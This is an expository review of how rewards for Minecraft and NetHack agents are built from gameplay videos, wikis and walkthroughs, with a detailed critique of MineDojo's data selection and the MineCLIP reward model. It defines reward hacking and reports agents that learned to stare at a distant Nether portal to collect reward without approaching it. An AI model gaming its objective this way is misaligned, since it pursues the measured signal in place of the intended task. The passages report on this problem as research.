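# Gameplay Videos, Fan Wikis and Walkthroughs as Sources of Reward for Game-Playing Agents

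## How player-made material becomes a reward

Game-playing agents are programs that pick the moves in a video game. Many learn by trial and error. The program plays, receives a reward, which is a number that is higher when it has done well, and changes its play to get more. In some games the reward is easy to find because the game keeps a score that tracks what players care about. In others nobody has a good way to compute it, and some researchers have built it from the commentated videos, fan wikis and walkthroughs (written or filmed step-by-step guides to completing a game) that players made for one another. Researchers have also used developers' manuals.

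Players make this material for other players. They record what they think others will want to watch and write down what they think others will need to know, and researchers then discard part of the result. A reward built on it may therefore favour feats, rare finds and recommended routes over the ordinary play that fills most of a game. Whether it does depends a good deal on how researchers compute the reward from the material.

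### Reinforcement learning and reward

The trial-and-error method is reinforcement learning. At each step the agent is in some state *s* of the game and takes an action *a*, and a rule called the reward function gives it a number, *R(s, a)*. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, so as to raise the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

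where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes a reward now worth more than the same reward later. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with supervised learning, where a system copies recorded behaviour and can do little that its examples lack. A reinforcement learner can find ways of playing that nobody showed it. It can also find ways of collecting reward that the designer never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. A person can write the reward function by hand, or fit it to data, in which case it is a reward model.

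A sparse reward pays only when the agent reaches the goal. That is easy to write and often useless, because an agent that starts out pressing buttons at random may never reach the goal and so never receives anything to learn from. A dense reward also pays for partial progress. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MINEDOJO*, a research platform built on the game Minecraft, give a good example. The task is to milk a cow. The agent starts with an empty bucket, and a cow, a sheep and a pig stand nearby. The hand-written reward at step *t* is

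$$r_t = 10\,\max(d_{\min,t-1}-d_{\min,t},\,0) + 200\cdot\mathbb{1}(\text{milk collected})$$

where *d*<sub>min,t</sub> is the closest the agent has come to the cow so far. If the agent closes the gap from 12 blocks to 2, it earns 100 on the way, and the milk adds 200. Walking off and coming back earns nothing, since only a new closest approach counts. Agents that trained on this reward milked the cow in 62.8% of test episodes, averaged over three training runs that differed wildly from each other. Agents that received only the final success signal never managed it. Sparse rewards did not fail everywhere, though: on the task of fighting a spider they reached 47.8%, probably because a spider comes to the player and a cow doesn't.

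Designers sometimes add an intrinsic reward, which guides exploration and is separate from the game's own score or goal. Yu and colleagues give the common formula as a weighted sum, *r* = λ*r*<sub>int</sub> + (1 − λ)*r*<sub>ext</sub>, where λ is between 0 and 1 and *r*<sub>ext</sub> is the ordinary reward for the task. One popular intrinsic reward is given to the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) say it builds "reward bridges" between the few places where the game itself gives a reward.

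### Minecraft and NetHack

Minecraft generates a new landscape of blocks for each world. Players dig up materials, craft tools, build, farm and fight. They get hungry, monsters come out at night, and a player who dies drops everything and starts again from a fixed point in the same world. The game has no score to raise and no story to follow, and many players ignore its optional final monster, the Ender dragon. The little structure it has comes mostly from its tech tree, the order in which tools and materials unlock one another: wood, then stone, then iron, then diamond.

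Writing a reward for Minecraft by hand therefore requires choosing a task and then engineering a reward specific to it. For example, a cow runs away when hit, so Fan and colleagues added 5 points for each valid hit and then reset the record of the agent's closest approach, so that chasing the cow would be rewarded again. They wrote dense rewards for only a small subset of their 1,581 tasks with an automatic success test, because of the effort involved. Other tasks have no such test. The simulator has no list of where the oceans and portals are in a random world, and searching every block for them would be far too slow. It is also hard to imagine an automatic test for "build a haunted house with zombie inside".

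In NetHack, by contrast, the goal is clear but almost nobody reaches it. The game dates from 1987 and draws its dungeon in text characters. The player descends through more than 50 levels, most of them randomly generated, fetches the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom, and carries it back up and out to offer it to a god. When the character dies, the game deletes the saved file and the player starts again at the top of a new dungeon, where even the labels on potions and scrolls have changed their meaning. *Dungeons and Data* (2022) notes that people can take years to win once. Experts reach the reward for winning after tens of thousands of turns, and the average successful player after hundreds of thousands.

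NetHack keeps a score that rises with the depth reached, the monsters killed, the gold collected and the items identified. But Küttler and colleagues point out that expert players can win while keeping the score as low as possible, and that winning games on one public server ended with anything from the low hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of points. Maximising the score is therefore related to winning but is a different goal. They still recommended the score as a sensible measure of progress, because in 2020 they thought winning was out of reach for machine learning in the foreseeable future. They also released small hand-written tasks, such as finding the stairs or eating something.

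The difficulty has lasted. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark for language models that play games, still attributed the poor performance of agents that learn NetHack from scratch to sparse reward, long games and randomness. Outside these two games, *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset* (2026) notes that collecting rewards requires access to the game's engine or awkward workarounds such as reading the game's memory while it runs. It also notes that a reward that overvalues pawns can produce a chess player that takes pawns and loses. Its solution relies on experts being able to describe easily in words what they struggle to compute. Players have been describing these games in words for decades.

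### What players and developers make

Narrated video is the largest source. For MineDojo (2022), Fan and colleagues collected more than 730,000 Minecraft videos from YouTube, roughly 300,000 hours, with 2.2 billion words of English transcript. The transcripts are time-aligned, meaning that each phrase is marked with the moment the player spoke it, so a researcher can cut out the seconds of video around a given word. Some uploaders supply the transcript; otherwise YouTube's software transcribes or translates the speech, and the result may contain errors. MineDojo's website distinguishes tutorials, in which a player demonstrates a task for people who want to do it, from general gameplay videos, in which someone plays for an audience. General gameplay videos are much more plentiful and need not teach anything in particular.

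Players write wikis for other players who pause mid-game to look something up. Fan and colleagues copied 6,735 pages of the Minecraft wiki, which has catalogues of creatures, recipes for every craftable object and some step-by-step tutorials. The NetHack wiki covers a game with over 450 items and 580 types of monster. NetHack players also write "spoilers", which give away the game's secrets. Developers write manuals for newcomers, and NetHack comes with an official guidebook.

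Walkthroughs suit some games better than others. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old Atari game that researchers use to test exploration, the same moves lead to the same result, so a guide can prescribe every step. NetHack's levels are random, so the community's advice has to stay general, as Küttler and colleagues observe. Minecraft falls between the two because its terrain changes from world to world but its tech tree does not. Guides can recommend an order of steps, but not where to dig. This order, which most recordings also follow, is the standard route.

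### Three routes from material to reward

Researchers cut narrated videos into short clips and train a contrastive video-text model to give high scores to clips and texts that occurred together and low scores to those that did not. During reinforcement learning, the model scores the last few seconds of the agent's screen against a text description of the task, and this score serves as a dense reward. MineCLIP, which Fan and colleagues trained on their YouTube videos, is a reward model of this kind.

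One method rewards an agent for getting further through footage of someone playing, for instance each time the agent's screen comes to resemble the next marked point. A variant, the likelihood reward, uses a model trained on recorded play and rewards the agent when what happens on screen matches the model's predictions. Neither method uses language, so the footage can come with or without commentary.

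To find out what counts as progress in a game, a researcher can have a language model extract goals from a manual or wiki page. Alternatively, the researcher can ask the model which of two game events is better, relying on what it learned in training. Motif, a method for NetHack, turns such comparisons into an intrinsic reward.

### Where selection enters

The oldest part of the worry comes from research on text. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, asked whether a program can learn how common things are from how often people write about them. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of Web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. People "won the race" more than six times as often as they "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. Mentions of plane crashes outnumbered mentions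 of motorcycle crashes by more than two to one, in a country that had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006. They call this gap between the world and its description in text "reporting bias".

They suggest that the bias arises because speakers leave out what listeners can be expected to know already and talk about what interests people, however rare it is. They also suggest that the bias varies by genre, which matters for games because an encyclopaedia-like wiki has little in common with excited video commentary. They note that text still conveys ordinary facts indirectly, through what speakers take for granted. For example, "both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs.

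Language models trained on such text might inherit the distortion or correct it. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi found that an earlier generation of models did some of both. The models estimated the plausibility of common, seldom-mentioned things better than raw counts would, but they overestimated very rare things even more than their training text did. How much of this applies to current models is an open question.

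Video adds further places where something gets lost:

- **Upload selection** is the difference between all play and the play that players choose to record and publish. Someone who spends an evening getting lost in a cave may well not post it.
- **Narration selection** is the difference between what happens in a video and what the player talks about. A player can dig for ten minutes while discussing plans for a castle.
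- **A dataset filter** is a rule by which researchers keep or drop videos, pages or clips. Fan and colleagues dropped videos with fewer than 100 views, for example, and chose their training clips by searching the transcripts for the names of Minecraft things.

*NitroGen* (2026), which trains agents to copy players' button presses and uses no reward, filtered its gameplay data because training on 71,000 raw hours made the model predict "press nothing" too often. Players often press nothing during ordinary play, so a representative sample of play is not necessarily the most useful training data.

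### Cobblestone and diamonds

A hypothetical example shows how differently these selections affect the three routes. Gathering cobblestone is an ordinary act. Players collect hundreds of blocks of this grey rubble, which comes from mining stone, and use it to make stone tools and furnaces. Finding diamonds is a feat, because they lie deep underground and mining them requires an iron pickaxe.

Suppose a researcher rewards an agent using a model, trained on narrated gameplay videos, that scores how well the screen matches the text "gather cobblestone". Players cut or speed up much of their digging before they upload it, and they talk about other things while they dig, so few clips pair the word with the act. Some pair it with a finished cobblestone wall instead. A keyword filter that contains "cobblestone" but not "cobble" loses a few more clips. Diamond finds are better represented because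 players keep the footage and shout the word with the ore on screen, and any list of Minecraft items includes diamonds. The model would probably end up better at recognising a diamond find than cobblestone gathering. The researcher's text would still set the task, so the agent would not start hunting diamonds, but its reward signal for cobblestone would be less clear.

Suppose the researcher rewards progress along one uncut recording of a player's first diamond in Minecraft. The recording shows the player gathering cobblestone, even if the player never mentions it, because mining iron requires a stone pickaxe. The agent earns reward for gathering about as much as the player did at about the same point. The choice of recording introduces selection, because a run that found diamonds in twenty minutes is more likely to be online than one that found none in three hours. An edited video may also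 leave out the digging, so the agent would get no reward during that stage.

When the source is text, the reward depends heavily on how the researcher uses it. The wiki has a page for cobblestone and a page for diamonds, however often players handle either, and a reward that follows the recipes will include cobblestone because the stone pickaxe requires it. If the researcher instead asks a language model whether picking up cobblestone or finding a diamond is better progress, the answer will presumably be the diamond, even though a player with a wooden pickaxe and no stone needs cobblestone next. That could be because diamonds come later in the tech tree or because people write about them more, and the researcher can't tell which from the answer alone.

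## What players record, and what dataset builders keep

The cobblestone example depends on the assumption that players publish their diamond finds and leave out most of their digging. Anyone who has watched Minecraft videos will probably find that plausible, but it is hard to quantify. Measuring upload selection would require a log of everything a group of players did and a record of which parts they published. YouTube's own figures, surveys of uploaders and collections of clips all start from what was published, without a log of ordinary play to compare it with. They can therefore show what sort of thing players publish, but very little about how much play it came from.

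### What players publish

Most players probably publish nothing. In a YouGov survey for the German Games Industry Association, 19% of gamers in Germany said they could imagine filming themselves and making the videos public. The share who actually do so is presumably smaller.

In *Fame and fortune, or just fun*, Törhönen, Sjöblom and colleagues surveyed 377 people in 2017 who made videos for services such as YouTube and Twitch. Not all of them made gaming videos, and more than a third lived in Finland. People who enjoyed the work, liked the social contact or felt they were getting better at it were more likely to say they would continue. Income and career hopes had no clear link with plans to continue. They were linked with longer weekly hours, but all the factors in the model together explained only 5.5% of the variation in hours. Nearly half of the respondents (45.8%) earned something from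 their videos. *Not Content to Just Be a Gamer*, which draws on interviews with 11 gaming creators with small audiences, also found that social contact and a sense of competence mattered.

Neither study asked which sessions people choose to upload. I can only guess from the motives for recording, but someone who records to show skill or entertain others has little reason to post forty minutes of routine play.

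YouTube's *One Trillion Minecraft Views* (2021) covers twelve years of uploads and views and identifies eight trends. "100 Days" videos show someone trying to survive that long in hardcore mode, where the first death ends the game. In "Minecraft, But ..." videos, players show off by manipulating the game as well as playing it. Speedrunners try to finish the game as fast as they can. The other five trends are animation, music parodies, role-play, Hunger Games-style contests and group series on shared servers.

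Some of this contains no gameplay. 9to5Google reported from the same data that animation was the most popular form of Minecraft video. But YouTube ranked by views, so even a million recordings with forty views each would hardly show up. The ranking is better evidence of what audiences watched than of what players uploaded.

It is still useful because it describes YouTube at roughly the time Fan and colleagues collected their data, between December 2021 and May 2022. The mix of popular videos has since changed, so the MineDojo collection reflects earlier tastes. Breuer (2025), in YouTube's review of that year, lists user-made games on Roblox, a platform where people build games for one another, among the subjects that dominated its trending topics.

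Players also post clips of bugs. In *Searching bug instances in gameplay video repositories*, Taesiri, Macklon and colleagues wanted a search engine that would find a clip of a bug from a description such as "a horse in the air". They collected 26,954 clips of 1,873 games from r/GamePhysics, a Reddit forum for strange game behaviour. When they labelled the clips from one Assassin's Creed game by hand, they found twelve of a person falling from the sky, eight of a horse running on two legs, and one of a whale floating in the air.

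Players post bugs as well as triumphs, but a whale in the air is as unusual as a diamond find. The forum asks for oddities, so nobody posts a horse just for walking on the ground. The researchers then filtered the posts further. They dropped spam, posts with a score below one, and clips outside the range of 2 to 60 seconds, since long videos contain too many different events. Of the 278 Assassin's Creed clips, they kept 220 after removing those with poor picture quality or no visible bug. This selection makes sense for a bug search engine, but it means that nobody can work out from the clips how often a horse glitches.

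### What editing removes

Editing can remove a lot more from a recording. Much of Minecraft consists of holding down a button to dig, walking, or waiting for crops to grow and furnaces to finish, and video makers commonly cut these stretches or speed them up.

The "100 Days" videos illustrate how much of their play people cut. A Minecraft day lasts 20 real minutes, so a hundred days take about 33 hours, or a little over half that if the player sleeps through every night. The videos in MineDojo average about 24 minutes (300,000 hours divided by 736,940 videos), so a "100 Days" video of average length would show roughly 1 or 2% of the play. Real ones may well run longer, but even a two-hour video would leave out most of it.

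Editors also cut some parts of play more than others. They may remove the walk to a cave but keep the discovery of ore at the end, so the player in the finished video leaves home and reaches the ore a few seconds later. Such a video is a poor source for an agent that needs to learn the walk.

Not all creators edit their footage. Of those whom Törhönen and colleagues surveyed, 61.3% made both live streams and pre-recorded videos, and another 6.4% only streamed. Streamers can't cut the digging out of a live broadcast, though some may do the dull work between streams. Fan and colleagues end their chart of video lengths at the 85th percentile because the longest videos run for many hours, and I expect many of those are saved streams. Speedrunners also usually publish whole runs, since other players check them, but they play the game in an unusual way.

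It is unclear how much of MineDojo's video is uncut. MineDojo's *Use the Knowledge Base* lists each video's title, link, view and like counts, length and frame rate, none of which shows whether the video was edited.

### How MineDojo chose its videos

Fan and colleagues describe their collection in five steps:

1. They searched YouTube for channels with terms such as "Minecraft", "Minecraft Guide", "Minecraft Walkthrough" and "Minecraft Beginner". They looked for channels because YouTube caps the number of results that a program can get from a search.
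2. They listed every video that each channel had uploaded.
3. They dropped videos that the uploader had not put in YouTube's Minecraft category. A gaming news channel, for instance, covers many other games.
4. They favoured videos with English transcripts. They also dropped videos with fewer than 100 views, videos shorter than a minute, videos taller than they are wide, and age-restricted videos.
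5. They ran the titles and descriptions through Detoxify, a program trained on Wikipedia comments that estimates how likely a text is to contain threats, insults, obscenity and the like. If any estimate came out above 0.5, they deleted the video.

This left 736,940 videos. They don't say how many each step removed. For legal reasons, they released only the list of videos and its metadata, so anyone who wants the footage has to download whatever is still online.

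In the datasheet, Fan and colleagues answered "No" to the question of whether the data's composition, or the way they collected and cleaned it, might affect future uses. I don't think that is right, given the list above. Elsewhere they describe the knowledge base as built without human curation. That is true of the scripts, but the players had done plenty of curating before the scripts ran.

The table gives my reading of what each rule could have changed. Building the collection with and without a rule would settle the question, but the dataset builders did not run that experiment.

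| Rule | What it could favour | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Channel search with guide terms | Channels that teach the game, and channels that YouTube's search ranks highly | Restrict the data to guides, because a channel's other Minecraft videos came along too |
| Uploader's category | Videos with accurate labels | Separate play from animations or parodies in the same category |
| English transcript | Players who talk, in English or in a language that YouTube translates | Make the talk match the screen |
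| At least 100 views | Channels with some audience | Single out hits, since 150 views counts the same as 150 million |
| One minute or longer, not upright | Longer videos over phone-style shorts | Keep out heavily edited videos |
| Detoxify | Mildly worded titles and descriptions | Screen the commentary, which it never processed |

Of the filtering rules, the minimum of 100 views sounds most like a preference for impressive play. *Dialing for Videos* (McGrady, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) drew a random sample of all YouTube videos. The median video had 35 views, according to *Research reveals YouTube's most secret stats*, a summary of that work by the market-research firm IntoTheMinds. A minimum of 100 would therefore remove more than half of YouTube. It is still low, because *How big is YouTube*, a post about the same sampling project, puts videos with 10,000 or more views at roughly 4% of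 the sample. The rule therefore lets through many obscure videos with between 100 and 10,000 views.

These figures cover the whole site, and Minecraft videos may differ. Channels that turn up in a search also probably have more viewers than a random channel, which would leave fewer videos for the 100-view minimum to remove. I suspect the channel search shaped the collection more than the minimum did, though there is no count to confirm it.

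A video's view count also reflects more than the quality of play, so a video of ordinary play may be popular because the player is funny. *Video gaming spectatorship*, which reports on three online discussion groups with 100 members of gameplay communities, found that the appeal of the person playing was the most important reason to watch. Learning something and previewing a game also mattered.

Researchers could now check much of this. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) presents tools for randomly sampling YouTube and TikTok. Researchers could draw random Minecraft videos, apply MineDojo's rules and see which ones they remove. That would measure the dataset filter but not upload selection, because play that nobody recorded isn't on YouTube.

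All of these rules keep or drop whole videos. Most of them use labels and counts, and none detects particular events on the screen. They can change the mix of videos, but they can't select the minute with the diamonds over the ten minutes with the cobblestone in the same video. If cobblestone is scarce in the footage, the more likely cause is the player's choices when recording and later cutting the video. Fan and colleagues did filter within videos when they chose clips to train MineCLIP, but they did so by searching for words.

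### Reddit and the Minecraft Wiki

MineDojo also contains 345,876 posts and 6.6 million comments from r/Minecraft, Reddit's main Minecraft forum. Fan and colleagues collected posts from the forum's first day onward, kept those with a score of at least 5 that were not marked unsafe for work, and again used Detoxify.

A Reddit post starts with one point from its own author, so it needs a net four votes from other users to reach a score of 5. The minimum of one that Taesiri and colleagues used removes only posts that readers voted down. A picture of a castle will usually reach 5, but a beginner's question about why the furnace won't light may not, though it is much closer to ordinary play. Some of those questions probably still appear in the comments, which had no minimum score.

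The 6,735 wiki pages did not have to pass such a test, and they include a table of what villagers trade, a page about wood blocks and a guide to a player's first day.

Wiki editors also work under different rules from video makers. A page covers a block, item, creature or mechanic, and has to describe how it behaves for every player. Other editors can correct the page or remove what doesn't belong. Advice on how to play mostly goes into separate tutorials. Editors have no place on these pages to report their own finds, and they don't gain subscribers by making a page more exciting. A video maker has one session to show and an audience to keep, and almost half of the creators in the survey by Törhönen and colleagues also had some money at stake.

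This removes much of the bias towards impressive feats, but it still doesn't reflect how often players do each thing, since cobblestone and diamonds get a page each. A recipe also lists what a stone pickaxe is made of, but doesn't show that nearly everyone makes one early in the game.

None of this affected the 2022 agents, because Fan and colleagues did not train them on the wiki or Reddit. They suggested that others might use the wiki's recipes for planning and the Reddit posts to teach language models to write instructions.

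### Where the goals came from

Player-made material did shape that work through its tasks. MineDojo has 1,560 "Creative" tasks, which have no simple automatic test for success. Fan and colleagues thought up 216 of them, 1,042 came from YouTube tutorials, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 generated the remaining 302.

To find tasks in tutorials, the dataset builders searched for playlists with the phrases "Minecraft Tutorial" and "Minecraft Guide" and filtered out low-quality videos. Then a person saw only the title of each video and accepted or rejected it as a possible task within a few seconds. For each accepted video, a person got the full video and its description and could still reject it, adjust the start and end times, or rewrite the text into a goal.

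Judging by title is quick, but it favours videos whose title names a finished thing. "How to make a lava door" passes, while "Episode 14" presumably fails, even if it shows the farming and repair work that most players spend their time on. The results include "make an automated mining machine", "grow cactus up to the sky" and, among the examples on the MineDojo site, a statue of an Xbox One controller. They also include humbler tasks, such as "light up caves" and "build crop farms". But people make tutorials about things that others don't already know how to do, so they have little reason to cover routine activities such as walking home before dark.

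The GPT-3 tasks also depend on this. Each time Fan and colleagues asked the model for more tasks, they showed it a few that they had written or taken from YouTube, though the model could add ideas from its training text.

The 1,581 "Programmatic" tasks, which have an automatic test, were made differently. For the harvest tasks, Fan and colleagues listed target items, starting equipment and world conditions such as terrain and weather, generated every combination, and removed the impossible ones, such as farming certain plants in a desert. Collecting wool is easy with shears and a sheep nearby, but much harder for an agent that has to make the shears and find a sheep. They built the combat tasks in the same way from a list of creatures, and also used templates for the tech-tree tasks, such as finding the materials for a wooden sword and crafting it.

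Under this system, any item on the list gets a task, regardless of its popularity. This largely removes the effect of popularity but introduces an equally artificial bias, because items that work with many combinations of terrain and equipment get more tasks whether or not players care about them.

In the normal game, players have to stay fed and survive the night whatever else they are doing, but only two of the 1,581 tasks are about survival. One starts the agent with nothing, and the other gives it a sword and some food. Survival apparently offers few ways to vary a task, while harvesting offers hundreds. Researchers can still train on the two survival tasks as often as they like, but an agent's ability to survive will barely affect its average success over the whole suite.

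Fan and colleagues put one more task in its own category, called "Playthrough". The agent starts with empty hands in a new world and has to kill the Ender dragon. Many players never try to kill it, but Fan and colleagues say that doing so counts as beating the game in the traditional sense and may take an ordinary player many days. An agent would need hundreds of thousands of steps, and they call the task a moonshot. It is a reasonable test of long planning, but as a picture of what Minecraft players want, it has the same problem as the speedruns, which also end with the dragon.

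The dataset builders also asked GPT-3 for step-by-step guidance on some tasks. Its plan for a gold pickaxe follows the standard route through trees, stone, cobblestone, iron and gold, but it has the agent collect iron ingots straight from the rock, skipping the step of smelting the ore in a furnace. One example can't show that this error comes from the way people write about the game, and the 2022 agents never received the guidance.

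## How MineCLIP turns narrated Minecraft videos into a reward

The 2022 agents got their reward from MineCLIP, a video-text model that Fan and colleagues trained on narrated YouTube clips. The model is now four years old, which is old for this field. Later researchers found specific faults in it, and some now get their rewards from general-purpose AI models instead. MineCLIP is still a very direct example of a reward made from players' commentary, and the work that corrected its faults kept most of its parts.

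### From transcripts to clips

Fan and colleagues cut their training data out of the videos in five steps:

1. They listed the names of Minecraft's creatures, blocks and items.
2. They searched the transcripts for those names and took 640,000 matching passages.
3. They lengthened each passage by a random amount, to between 16 and 77 tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one, and 77 is the most that the model can read.
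4. They picked a random moment during the passage.
5. They cut a clip of 8 to 16 seconds around that moment.

Even at 16 seconds each, the 640,000 clips total about 2,800 hours, under 1% of the footage in the collection. How clips are selected therefore matters a great deal, and these were selected because someone said the name of a thing.

If a player says "now I use the bucket on the cow" while milking, the text matches the clip. If the player says "my cow died yesterday" while walking through a cave, the keyword search still matches "cow" and produces a clip with no cow in it. If the player milks the cow while talking about lunch, the search finds nothing, because it selects clips by their narration. The keyword list also contains things rather than actions, so a clip of somebody chasing an animal gets in because the animal is on the list.

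None of the five steps balances the number of clips per name. A creature that players mention often presumably supplies many more clips than a block they seldom mention, although the researchers published no count by name.

### Two encoders and a contrastive loss

Most of MineCLIP comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. A text encoder turns a sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers. An image encoder turns each of 16 video frames into a vector of 512 numbers, and an aggregator merges these into one vector for the whole clip. Fan and colleagues trained the new parts and retrained only the last two layers of each CLIP encoder.

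MineCLIP's aggregator has two versions. One averages the 16 frame vectors, so a clip gets the same score whether it is played forwards or backwards. The attention version passes the vectors through a small neural network that takes their order into account. It is slower but generally gave the better reward.

Training uses a loss called InfoNCE. The computer takes a batch of pairs, where clip *i* has the vector *v<sub>i</sub>* and its own text has the vector *t<sub>i</sub>*, and adjusts the encoders to make the following quantity small:

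$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i\left[\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{v_i\cdot t_j/\lambda}}+\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{v_j\cdot t_i/\lambda}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right text for a clip out of all the texts in the batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right clip for a text. The temperature λ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Suppose a batch has four pairs, and a clip's similarity (after dividing by λ) is 2 with its own text and 0 with the other three. The first fraction is then e²/(e² + 3), or about 0.71. If training raises the similarity from 2 to 4, the fraction rises to about 0.95 and the loss falls.

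MineCLIP is trained to match each clip with its text, and the wrong answers are the other texts in the batch. When those are about furnaces, boats and creepers, the model can match a cow clip with its text just by detecting a cow. Whether the player is milking the cow or standing ten blocks away makes hardly any difference to the loss. This is an inference from the formula, but it fits what later researchers measured.

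### Scoring the last 16 frames

During reinforcement learning, MineCLIP compares a clip of the agent's 16 most recent frames with the task's text and with several other texts that act as wrong answers. For "shear a sheep", those might include "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow". MineCLIP then outputs *P<sub>G</sub>*, the probability that the task's text is the one that matches the clip.

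Fan and colleagues turned this probability into a reward in two ways. They called the first DIRECT:

$$r=\max\left(P_G-\frac{1}{N_T},\,0\right)$$

*N<sub>T</sub>* is the number of texts, so 1/*N<sub>T</sub>* is the probability of picking the right text at random. With four texts, a *P<sub>G</sub>* of 0.7 gives a reward of 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45, and a *P<sub>G</sub>* of 0.2 gives a reward of 0 because it is below 0.25.

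The subtraction greatly improved the results. Agents trained on DIRECT milked the cow in 64.5% of episodes (an episode is one attempt at the task) and killed the cow in 83.5%. Agents trained on the raw probability did so in 8.6% and 0%. One possible reason is that the raw probability always gives the agent a little reward, whatever it does, and finishing the task stops that reward by ending the episode.

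DIRECT has a problem with things that don't move. When the task was to find a Nether portal, a gateway to another of the game's worlds, agents could learn to stare at the portal from a distance without walking up to it. That is a sensible way to collect this reward. If a distant portal gives a *P<sub>G</sub>* of 0.8 against four texts, staring pays 0.55 at every step, or 110 over 200 steps. The second formula, DELTA, pays for the change instead:

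$$r_t=P_{G,t}-P_{G,t-1}$$

Ignoring the discount factor, these rewards add up to the last probability minus the first. An agent that spots the portal gets 0.55 once and nothing more for standing there. If it turns away, it loses that reward. Tasks involving cows need this adjustment less, because cows wander out of view and the agent has to follow them to keep getting reward.

Fan and colleagues say that DELTA worked better for static targets, but their published comparison covers only the four animal tasks, where DELTA did badly, with 7.6% on milking and 0% on hunting the cow. They used DELTA for the four Creative tasks and DIRECT for the other eight.

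Both rewards depend on a stretch of play, so two agents seeing the same screen can get different rewards. In the usual theory, the reward *R(s, a)* depends only on the current state and action, which is why *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning with sub-goals, calls the MineCLIP reward non-Markovian.

MineCLIP has 150 million parameters, so running it at every step of play takes a lot of compute. The researchers computed the text vector once per task, and they stored and reused the frame vectors, since each window of 16 frames shares 15 with the one before. They also had each agent imitate its own best past episodes (self-imitation) so that it would learn more from each hour of play.

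### The problem of jerky play

An agent early in training picks its actions partly at random, so in Minecraft the camera jumps about and the character changes direction several times a second. MineCLIP learned from smooth human recordings, and Fan and colleagues found that its scores got much worse on this kind of footage. Jerky play also made some tasks nearly impossible, because breaking a block or killing an animal can take several attack actions in a row.

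They added a penalty for sudden changes of mind:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i=1}^{|W|-1}\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_{t-|W|+i}\right)$$

Here π<sub>t</sub> is the set of probabilities the agent gives its possible actions at step *t*, and KL measures how much two such sets differ. The window |*W*| is three steps, so the penalty grows as the agent's current probabilities differ more from those of the last two steps.

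This is broadly a problem of which videos get uploaded. The videos show players who can hold a mouse steady, so a reward model trained on them is least reliable when a beginner agent needs guidance. The size of the effect is unclear, though, because the researchers report no success rates without the penalty. A later group left out both the smoothing and the self-imitation and still got good results from MineCLIP on several tasks.

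### The twelve tasks

Fan and colleagues tested the reward on eight programmatic tasks, which have an automatic success test, and four Creative tasks, which don't. They trained one agent for each group of four tasks and compared MineCLIP with a hand-written dense reward, the success signal alone, and OpenAI's original CLIP. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs with 200 test episodes each.

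| Task | MineCLIP (attention) | MineCLIP (averaging) | Hand-written reward | Success signal only | Original CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 6.5 ± 3.5 | 62.8 ± 40.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 0.0 | 48.3 ± 35.9 | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Shear sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 52.3 ± 33.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 0.0 | 41.9 ± 33.0 | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.0 |
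| Fight spider | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 60.1 ± 42.5 | 87.5 ± 4.6 | 47.8 ± 33.8 | 0.0 |
| Fight zombie | 47.3 ± 10.6 | 72.3 ± 6.4 | 49.8 ± 26.9 | 8.8 ± 12.4 | 0.0 |
| Fight zombie pigman | 1.6 ± 2.3 | 0.0 | 13.6 ± 9.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fight enderman | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Find Nether portal | 37.4 ± 40.8 | 89.8 ± 5.7 | none | none | 26.3 ± 32.6 |
| Find ocean | 33.4 ± 45.6 | 54.3 ± 40.7 | none | none | 9.9 ± 14.1 |
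| Dig hole | 91.6 ± 5.9 | 88.1 ± 13.3 | none | none | 0.0 |
| Lay carpet | 97.6 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 1.0 | none | none | 0.0 |

On the eight programmatic tasks, the MineCLIP agents also received the true success signal, so they were not learning from YouTube alone. The comparison with the "success signal only" column is still quite clean, because the two rewards differ only in the MineCLIP score. Adding that score raised the success rate from 0% to 64.5% for milking and from 0.3% to 83.5% for hunting the cow, which is strong evidence that the videos taught the model something useful.

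The Minecraft footage mattered a lot. The original CLIP scored zero on all eight tasks, even the spider one, where an agent trained on the success signal alone did fairly well. Fan and colleagues suspect that Minecraft's blocky animals look so unlike real ones that CLIP's scores misled the agent.

MineCLIP's reward compares less well with the hand-written reward than MineDojo's description of it as "competitive" suggests. The attention version won on two tasks, one of them by 1.7 points with a spread of around 40 on both sides. (MineDojo counts three wins by including the averaging version's zombie result.) Averaged over the eight tasks, the attention version succeeded 37% of the time and the hand-written reward 45%. MineDojo concludes that the two are comparable because a paired *t*-test gave *p* = 0.40, but with eight pairs and this much noise, the test would miss a fairly large difference.

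The spread between runs matters as much as the averages. "Find ocean" scored 33.4 ± 45.6, about what you would get if one run mostly succeeded and two mostly failed. Anyone who trained a single agent on that task would have reached a conclusion about whether MineCLIP works that depended on which run they got.

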